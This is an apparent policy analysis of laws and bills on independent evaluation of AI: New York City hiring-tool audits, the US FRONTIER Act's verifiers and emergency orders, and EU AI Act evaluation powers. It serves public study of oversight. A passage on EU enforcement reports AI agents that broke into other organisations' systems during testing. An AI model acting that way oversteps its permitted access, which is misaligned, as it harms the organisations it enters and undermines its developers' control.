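This is an evaluation rather than a compliance audit. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though discrimination law still applies.

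For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, under 5%, and the required notices from 13. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer makes that judgment itself, and someone looking at its website can't tell whether it is breaking the law, uses no such tool or has decided that its tool isn't covered.

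The city could check whether companies comply, but it has made little effort to do so. The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) examined the city's enforcement over the law's first two years and found that the responsible department had received only two complaints. Candidates rarely know that software rejected them, so they rarely complain. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

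An employer has little reason to publish an audit voluntarily, because poor ratios could help a rejected candidate sue, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500. Later violations carry fines of up to $1,500 each, and every day of use counts as a separate violation, but that matters only if someone is checking. The law also gives the auditor no right to demand data from the software's vendor, who often holds most of it. Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. Its thresholds are numerical, and so few companies meet them that a missing report would be obvious. A state that wanted audits of thousands of deployed products would face New York's problem, and would need a register of the products and an office to look for missing audits.

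### Chatbots and children

As introduced in 2025, California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, would have required regular third-party audits of these products. The version the governor signed that October has no outside audit, but it requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal users and to report on it to the state. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue, which the frontier AI laws of Illinois and California do not.

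In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California ballot measure that included independent child-safety audits. OpenAI's support suggests that companies don't object to every kind of outside audit. How useful such an audit was would depend on the auditors' access to accounts marked as teenagers' and to aggregate figures from real conversations. The clauses on frontier models were not written to provide that access.

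The Massachusetts bill also has a chapter on chatbots, but that chapter would only require businesses to tell people they are talking to a machine. Section 164 would have the attorney general study whether to license evaluators who assess models against best practices for preventing injuries and damage less severe than catastrophes, and report to the legislature. It would not impose a duty on any company.

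### Constitutional objections

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show police their guest records on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral person review a demand before they were punished for refusing. Governments have more freedom to inspect closely regulated industries, but the Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. In 2019, a federal judge applied *Patel* to bulk records and blocked a New York City ordinance that required Airbnb to hand over data on its hosts every month.

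Using private evaluators doesn't remove the Fourth Amendment problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, although it upheld the tests.

Illinois looks fairly safe from this objection. The developer picks the auditor and sets the security rules, and the attorney general has to go to court to collect a fine, so a judge hears the company's case first. A law that let evaluators enter without an invitation and demand records would be more exposed. It would need a quick way for a company to challenge a request before paying any penalty. Evaluators need that speed too, because a slow dispute could outlast their tests.

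Companies could also argue that forced disclosure takes their property without compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as property. A pesticide maker could claim a taking if the government disclosed data submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that the government might disclose them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists, which the state could then publish.

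That precedent should worry the drafters in Massachusetts, but the main threat to the tobacco companies' secrets in that case was publication. If an evaluator reads a document on the company's premises, under a duty of confidentiality, the document keeps most of its commercial value. The redaction clauses in Illinois and Massachusetts therefore help protect both measures from constitutional challenge, though they also keep evidence from the public. Letting the attorney general read the full report in confidence would carry much less risk than publishing it.

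The First Amendment objection concerns what companies must say. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Opinions are harder to compel, and in 2024 the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled against requirements in two California laws for that reason. One required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech (*X Corp. v. Bonta*). The other required online businesses to assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material (*NetChoice v. Bonta*).

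*NetChoice* makes it harder to defend child-safety audits of chatbots, and perhaps the Massachusetts risk reports, in which a developer must give its own view of how dangerous its models are. There are two good replies. The first is that both California cases involved judgments about which speech is harmful, whereas a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon measures what a product does. The second is that an independent evaluation is the evaluator's speech. Massachusetts would have the evaluator publish it and the company link to it, which is a lighter burden than the Illinois duty to post the auditor's report on the company's website. Requiring a company to give an evaluator access also compels much less speech than requiring it to publish, so a court could strike down the publication requirement and keep the access requirement.

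## What is proposed in the US Congress?

No federal law yet obliges a frontier developer to open its models or records to independent evaluators. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

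### An audit and an assessment

The bill would require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit, and the largest to also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). As in Illinois, the auditor would check whether a company kept the promises in its framework. The IVO could also say those promises were too weak, as evaluators could under the Massachusetts bill.

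| | Compliance audit (section 4(c)) | IVO assessment (section 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Large and very large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers |
| Question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Who does it | A competent third party, without a licence | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
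| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| First due | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the department licenses an IVO that can take a client |
| Security limits | May include bans on copying and note-taking | Must be reasonable and narrowly tailored |
| Fine for refusing access | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day |

A developer is *large* if, over the previous 36 months, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is *very large* if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must also have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Illinois. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one supporter says that tying the duties to heavy spending spares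 smaller companies needless red tape.

But a company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A company that had spent $20 billion on an unreleased model and sold almost nothing would need neither the audit nor the assessment, even though section 5 expressly covers risks from models that companies use only internally. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so covering such a company would take another act of Congress.

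The assessments could also start very late, and if no applicant qualifies for a licence, no company ever has to hire an IVO. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no private market for this work exists yet, so the government should do it first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a different federal framework, adds that because there are roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

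Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, prefers competing private organisations because they can keep improving their methods and the government can revoke their licences if their work fails. Fathom may eventually be right, but five clients won't support much competition. The simplest fix would be for the government's own testers to do the assessments until an organisation is licensed. The bill instead asks Congress's audit office for a yearly report on the state of the market.

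### What counts as adequate

An IVO must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. It defines catastrophic risk much as Illinois does, so an IVO would have no more reason than an Illinois auditor to mention bad medical advice.

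Weighing benefits against risks is an odd way to measure safety. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people, or 1,000 expected deaths. Its developer could forecast that the model will save far more people by speeding up cancer research, and no IVO could check that forecast in six months. The bill also doesn't explain whether profits count as benefits or how to compare money with lives. Two competent IVOs could therefore disagree about whether the same test results meant the company had passed.

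In the bill's favour, no developer could promise zero risk, and at least someone outside the company would weigh the risk. King praises the bill in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* for leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute, so that methods can change with the technology.

In September, ARI (2026) and other groups signed a letter asking the Senate to have the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet this request. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and would review them every year, but each developer would still choose the risk thresholds in its own framework.

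### What the evaluators could see

A very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for the work. This duty would cover staff interviews and apply throughout the year.

The access clause doesn't mention model weights, training data or source code, but the bill's section on state law lists all three among the kinds of access that states could no longer require. A developer could cite that difference to argue that access to "systems" means less than white-box access. Congress could prevent that argument by copying the list into the access clause. The bill also doesn't expressly require an IVO to test a model. An IVO's methods depend on the plan it submits to get its licence, and the department must find every element of that plan adequate.

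A developer could impose security rules on an IVO if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A requirement to read sensitive files in a supervised room would probably qualify, but a blanket ban on taking notes probably wouldn't. The compliance auditor has weaker protection because the bill expressly permits restrictions on its notes and copying, much as Illinois does.

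The IVO's report must describe any material limit on its scope, access or information. Apollo had to negotiate for a similar right at OpenAI. If a company withheld the logs of its monitoring system, the Commerce Department would learn of it from the report, and the attorney general could seek a fine and a court order. But the bill has no quick procedure for deciding whether an IVO's request was reasonable. A company that resisted a request in good faith for 60 days would risk a fine of up to $60 million, and if the IVO dropped its request, it would not get the evidence.

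Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records. The bill's text supports this objection, since it requires companies and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years but doesn't require developers to record safety decisions as they make them. An IVO could ask for the minutes of the meeting that approved a risky release and find that none exist.

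Employees might know what happened at such a meeting, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, so an engineer could tell the government about stolen model weights, but would have no such channel for reporting that managers had hidden test results from an IVO. The bill also doesn't protect employees from being fired for reporting.

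### What happens to a finding

Suppose an IVO finds that users can easily bypass a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. It must send its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company can't ask for softer wording before the government sees it.

By 15 March, 14 days after receiving the report, the company must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this response is adequate. By 31 March, 30 days after receiving the report, the company must send the department a post-assessment report with the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

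The department and the attorney general can get the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request. This is a substantial improvement on Illinois, which lets a developer redact even the state's copy. If either thinks the company has redacted too much, the department has 30 days to review the redactions. State attorneys general who have opted in to the scheme can ask for the same review.

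The public would see less, because the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the IVO's opinion on the company's reply. People could learn that the safeguards were weak but never find out whether the IVO thought the repair was good enough. The bill also exempts the material from freedom-of-information requests.

If a new version of the model invalidates an earlier conclusion before the next regular report, the IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days of determining this. The company then has seven days to describe its response, and the IVO has another seven to judge it. The department must receive both the response and the IVO's judgment within 21 days of the company receiving the supplemental report. The department can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. These rules suit products that change every few weeks, but only the regular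 reports must be published.

### Failing an assessment is not a violation

A company breaks the law if it refuses to give an IVO access, but not merely because the IVO finds its safeguards inadequate. The penalty clause covers failures to hire an IVO, give it access, answer its reports, obtain an extra assessment or publish, as well as material misstatements in a post-assessment report. It doesn't cover failures to achieve acceptable mitigation or carry out the IVO's recommendations. In the example, the company could promise to fix half the problems, receive an opinion that this was inadequate, forward the opinion to the department on time and owe no penalty.

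It isn't entirely clear whether the bill would allow developers to be forced to take corrective action. The bill refers to "corrective action obligations" but creates none for developers. It also requires the department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That might allow rules that force a developer to act, but the phrase appears in a list about licensing IVOs and may apply only to them. The penalty clause doesn't mention those rules.

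A bad assessment can still expose the company to liability if it shows that the company breached another duty. Section 4 requires a developer to comply with its own framework or face a fine of up to $1 million a day. If the company promised a filter in its framework and the IVO found that the company had not switched it on, the attorney general could sue. The attorney general would have no such case if the company had never promised a filter, so companies have a reason to promise as little as the department's minimum requirements allow.

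An IVO may refer violations of section 5, such as a company hiding records, to the attorney general and participating state attorneys general. It has no express power to refer a broken framework promise, which falls under section 4, so the attorney general would have to find any such breach in the report.

Congress may have had a good reason to stop there. If failing an assessment were a violation, a private body's opinion on an uncertain question could decide whether a company owed millions of dollars. But the bill could instead let the Commerce Department adopt an IVO's recommendation after hearing the company, then fine the company if it ignored the order. As written, the bill lets the government force a company to fix inadequate safeguards only if the government can show a breach of the framework or an imminent catastrophe.

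### Emergency orders

If an IVO determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. The secretary could also act without a referral, and the power applies to every frontier developer, including any with no revenue.

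The bill's term "imminent catastrophic risk" may cover disasters that are years away. The bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, which can already be present today. Developers would surely dispute that reading, and Congress could settle the matter by stating how soon the harm must be likely.

The first order is provisional. The secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. A company that receives the order on 1 April has until 11 April to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The order lapses by 16 May, and the secretary can issue a final order only while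 it is in force. If both sides used all their time, the secretary would have five days left to issue the final order.

A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it based on new findings. Only the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. could review it, and the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. The court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Before the final order, courts could review a provisional order only on a claim that the law or the secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose a product for six weeks before any judge considered the facts. That would be a serious harm to the company if the IVO was wrong, but a slower procedure might be useless against a model that was already helping attackers.

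Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The same section would also make an emergency order the only way for any federal agency, or the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This could conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill from July. That bill would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). If Congress passed both bills, the Kill Switch Act would have to refer expressly to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section to take effect alongside it.

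### What states could still do

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. Illinois's audits and the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts clearly fall within the second area. Much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could also be preempted. The bill also forbids states to "enforce" conflicting requirements, which suggests that it covers existing laws, though a state might argue that the word "new" exempts them.

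The bill could leave a period without mandatory audits, because its ban on state rules would take effect on enactment, while the first federal audits would come a year later and the IVO assessments later still. For example, if the bill became law in the middle of 2027, Illinois would lose the audits it requires from 1 January 2028, and the federal ones would not begin until the middle of that year.

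ARI objects to any override of state safeguards, and in its September letter it asks for a federal minimum that states may exceed. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the bill, argues for uniform standards instead of fifty sets of state rules. Rep. Lori Trahan's office points out that the sponsors narrowed the override after their June draft and that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, now backs the bill. But Public Knowledge also signed the September letter, so its support doesn't settle the dispute.

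The FRONTIER Act's override of state law is narrower than the June draft's. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, confirms that the June draft would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because those summaries don't concern catastrophic risk. However, the June override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, while the new one has no end date.

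The bill leaves states most of their power over everyday harms. New York City could keep its audits of hiring tools, and a state could require companion chatbot companies to give evaluators test accounts for teenagers. States' power over medical advice is less certain. Medical advice lies outside the three areas, but another clause preserves state rules for deployers only if those rules impose no duties on developers concerning model evaluation. OpenAI, which develops and deploys ChatGPT Health, could use that clause to resist a state access law.

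### The other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Under that draft, licensed IVOs would have audited all large frontier developers and reported to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. In their summary, which Cybersecurity Dive quotes, the lawmakers promised IVOs "sufficient access to company materials". The July bill replaced this with the fuller access clause and limited IVO assessments to the very largest companies.

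The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry complained about the draft's audits and data-sharing rules. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the sponsors then dropped the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

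Anthropic has circulated a rival bill, which Politico published in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

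Some of the criticism of Anthropic's draft also applies to the FRONTIER Act. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* points out that the draft applies only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same threshold and also gives exclusive power to the Secretary of Commerce. The important difference is that the secretary could stop a model first and defend the decision in court later, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to win in court before it could act.

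Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on state law. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline, which is not a bill, would require outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Evaluators inside a company could see more than those who must request each record. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the outline "regulatory capture".

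OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. By supporting it, the company accepts both licensed assessors with broad access and a federal power to suspend models. OpenAI would also benefit, because the bill would override the Massachusetts evaluations that the company opposes.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the government do the testing itself. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the most powerful developers would have to submit their models to an Energy Department programme before release or face steep daily fines. The bill would give the government more control over releases than the FRONTIER Act, which lets a company launch a model without waiting for an assessment. But it would do less for independent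 evaluators, who would get no access.

The White House has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Akin Gump reports that Trump's executive order of 2 June expressly rejected mandatory licensing or clearance of models before release. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators instead of models, which may make it easier for him to accept, but its emergency orders would still let his Commerce Secretary shut a model down. A second bipartisan group in the House released its own outline on 19 November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

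## What do the European Union and other jurisdictions require?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order a developer to open a general-purpose AI model to experts the Commission picks, and to fine the developer for refusing. Congress is still debating such a power. By early December the Commission had sent companies questions but had not announced an evaluation of any model.

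The EU's AI Act gives the Commission access to models, and experts share that access only while working on its behalf. The Act gives no right to people who want to test a model on their own initiative. The closest outsiders have to such a right is a requirement that large online platforms share some of their data with researchers approved by a regulator.

### Getting into a model

According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the Commission may evaluate a model to check whether the developer is meeting its obligations, but only after requesting information and receiving insufficient answers. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, without requesting information first.

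Systemic risks are large-scale risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and fundamental rights, so it is wider than the American definitions of catastrophic risk. It might cover the harm from a model that misled millions of patients, although the Commission would have to show that the harm came from the model's advanced capabilities.

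The Commission can act on its own initiative or on a warning. Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give facts and reasons, and may use information it gathered itself. A researcher with a worrying result could take it to the panel, but the panel does not have to send an alert, and the Commission does not have to act on one.

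Article 89 gives a right of complaint to *downstream providers*, the companies that build products on someone else's model. A hospital group that built a chatbot, for example, could complain that the model's developer had broken the Act. Researchers and patients have no equivalent right to complain about models, but they can still send information to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. Only a downstream provider whose complaint started a case, however, has a right to comment before the Commission closes it.

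Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, warned that a company that complains about its own supplier could face worse access or higher prices, and asked the Commission to keep complainants' names confidential by default. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, does not make them confidential by default. Anyone who volunteers a document, including an evaluator who sends in test results, accepts that the accused developer may get access to it. Normally only the developer's outside lawyers and experts see the unredacted file, and they must keep it confidential.

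### From the draft to the final rules

The Commission published a draft of the procedure in March 2026, which PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes at length. The Commission adopted the final version on 20 July, and the rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The final rules include nearly all of the powers in the draft.

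| | Draft, March 2026 | Final rules, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Commission may demand access | The same |
| Employee-level access | Commission may demand it | Commission may demand it, and the list is open-ended |
| Logs that track the evaluation | Developer may have to disable and remove them | Developer may have to disable them |
| Expert's contracts with developers | Those with the developer under evaluation, over 12 months | Those with any developer, over at least 12 months |
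| Expert's declaration of interests | Not required | Required |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Emergency measures before a case opens | Allowed | Allowed |

The clause on employees lets the Commission ask for whatever the company's own staff can see, much like the parity rule that Apollo Research proposed. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that this makes the standard depend on the company, and that developers can't contest the terms before they have to comply. The final rules keep the clause but require access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. A developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, though this doesn't normally suspend it.

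The final rules also forbid technical limits that would materially impede the work, and let the Commission set a minimum connection speed. A developer therefore couldn't comply by offering an interface too slow to complete the tests. Uuk had also asked for enough time for complex evaluations and for access to versions without safeguards. The rules leave the amount of time to be set in each decision. They don't mention versions without safeguards, but employee-level access should include them if the developer's staff can use them.

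The Commission can require a company to switch off session logs during an evaluation so that the company doesn't see the test questions, but only as far as is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Session logs also protect against theft, so switching them off removes a safeguard when outsiders may be handling the model's weights. The Commission should keep its own record of the sessions instead.

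The Commission chooses the experts. It can use a public call, a standing list or members of the scientific panel, and it must weigh their ties to the industry. Uuk and others wanted stricter rules on such ties. The developer may object in writing but has no veto. In this respect the EU goes further than Illinois, Massachusetts or the FRONTIER Act, under which the developer hires its own evaluator.

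### From an evaluation to a fine

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This gives an expert's finding more legal effect than the FRONTIER Act would, because the Commission can base a demand on the finding and fine a developer that ignores the demand.

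Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Refusing access to a model can bring the same fine as breaking the underlying rules. The Commission must show intent or negligence, send the developer its preliminary findings and consider a reply of up to 50 pages. It must generally impose the fine within five years of the conduct.

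In an emergency the Commission can act sooner, for example by keeping a model off the market on an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. Uuk wanted the text to confirm that this power also covers models already on sale and continues after a case opens. The final wording can be read to cover models already on sale, but it still mentions only measures "before opening proceedings". Once a case is open, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93.

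The public may learn very little from an evaluation, because the rules don't require the Commission to publish the findings. They also give researchers and civil-society groups no formal way to submit evidence during a case, although Uuk had asked for both. METR's agreement with Anthropic, despite its redactions, at least let METR publish its main conclusions.

### The first four months of enforcement

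The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the Office, describes the Office's earlier supervision as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready.

In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but Euractiv notes that it isn't quite clear how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

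In October the EU AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents that summer in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office had judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models.

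Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg story with anonymous sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the replies are insufficient, the Commission will be able to use the first ground for an Article 92 evaluation.

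Both incidents happened during testing, however, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers internal research. If it does not, the Commission may be unable to order access to an unreleased model.

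### What the Code of Practice asks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they meet the Act's requirements. PPC Land reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that committed to it and that Meta declined. The code's safety and security chapter contains two separate requests about independent external evaluators.

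Before releasing a model, a signatory should have qualified outsiders test it for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. It may skip the outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early for qualified testers, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

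The first exception is more troubling because the developer makes the comparison itself. If the developer's tests miss something, a new model can look no more dangerous than the old one. The search exception is easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company published a call.

After release, the signatory should give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. The signatory publishes its criteria for choosing evaluators and promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, for their tests or publications, provided they respect conditions on matters such as user data and public safety. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These promises amount to both safe harbours that researchers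 asked for in 2024, but they cover only evaluators the company has accepted and only systemic risks, so they would probably not help a team testing whether a chatbot recognises ketoacidosis.

The Code does not define "appropriate" access, but it indicates that 20 business days is enough time for most tests. A developer could argue that it had complied by giving an evaluator four weeks with a basic query interface.

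The Code's legal force is also limited. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the AI Act in July, such codes don't create a presumption of conformity, though developers may rely on a code that the authorities have found adequate. The Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but not to use outside evaluators. If a signatory skipped the outside test without a good reason, the AI Office couldn't fine it just for breaking the Code. It would have to show that the developer's remaining tests fell short of the Act's requirements.

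### Products already in use

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, supervise most AI systems. The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office sole charge of systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and of systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It makes exceptions for some products, including medical devices.

If OpenAI offered ChatGPT Health in the EU, the AI Office would supervise it, because OpenAI made both the product and the model. A national authority would supervise it instead if it counted as a medical device, but OpenAI's statement that the product isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment suggests it wouldn't. A national authority would also supervise a hospital group's chatbot built on the same model, so two products with the same fault could have different supervisors.

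For high-risk systems, the Act gives authorities full access to the documentation and the training and testing data. They can get the source code only if other methods have failed and they need it to judge compliance. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, also lets them carry out unannounced inspections, buy a product under a cover identity, and take it apart. A covert purchase would make it harder for a company to give the authority a special version.

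The AI Office can also order a company to provide access to its system, explain it, and keep relevant data. It may appoint outside experts and auditors to help. If a company refuses to submit to an investigation, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The rules for models also mention daily penalties but do not specify when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. Uuk pointed out this gap in the draft, and it remains in the final text. The Office must publish its decisions against operators of AI systems.

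It is easier to complain about a system than about a model. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think a system breaks the Act can file a complaint with the authority, so the Mount Sinai researchers or a rejected job applicant could file one. A national equality body can obtain documents through the authority. If the documents don't show whether a system discriminates, the body can ask the authority to organise a test.

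For many everyday products these powers will matter little until the high-risk rules apply, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed them.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 |
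| Ban on systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system that is already on the market on the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. A vendor could launch a CV screener in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to new customers for years. Most AI products change often, so the effect of the exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

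### Evidence and certificates

Article 14(5) of Regulation 2019/1020 lets a market surveillance authority use any information, document, finding or statement in its investigation, whatever its format. This includes tests by journalists and uninvited researchers. An authority in one country can also use evidence from an authority in another without further formalities.

If a company presents a test report or certificate from an accredited body, Article 11(5) obliges the authority to take due account of it, whereas using the researcher's failed tests is optional. This difference is defensible because accreditation is a check on competence that an unknown researcher hasn't passed. But it favours the company, which decides what to submit, and a certificate may describe a version that the company has since replaced. After considering the certificate, the authority can still find that the product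 breaks the law.

It is slightly less certain that the AI Office has the same freedom to use evidence. According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, the Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, but the operative clause lists particular articles and paragraphs and omits Article 14(5). A court would probably not exclude a good test for that reason.

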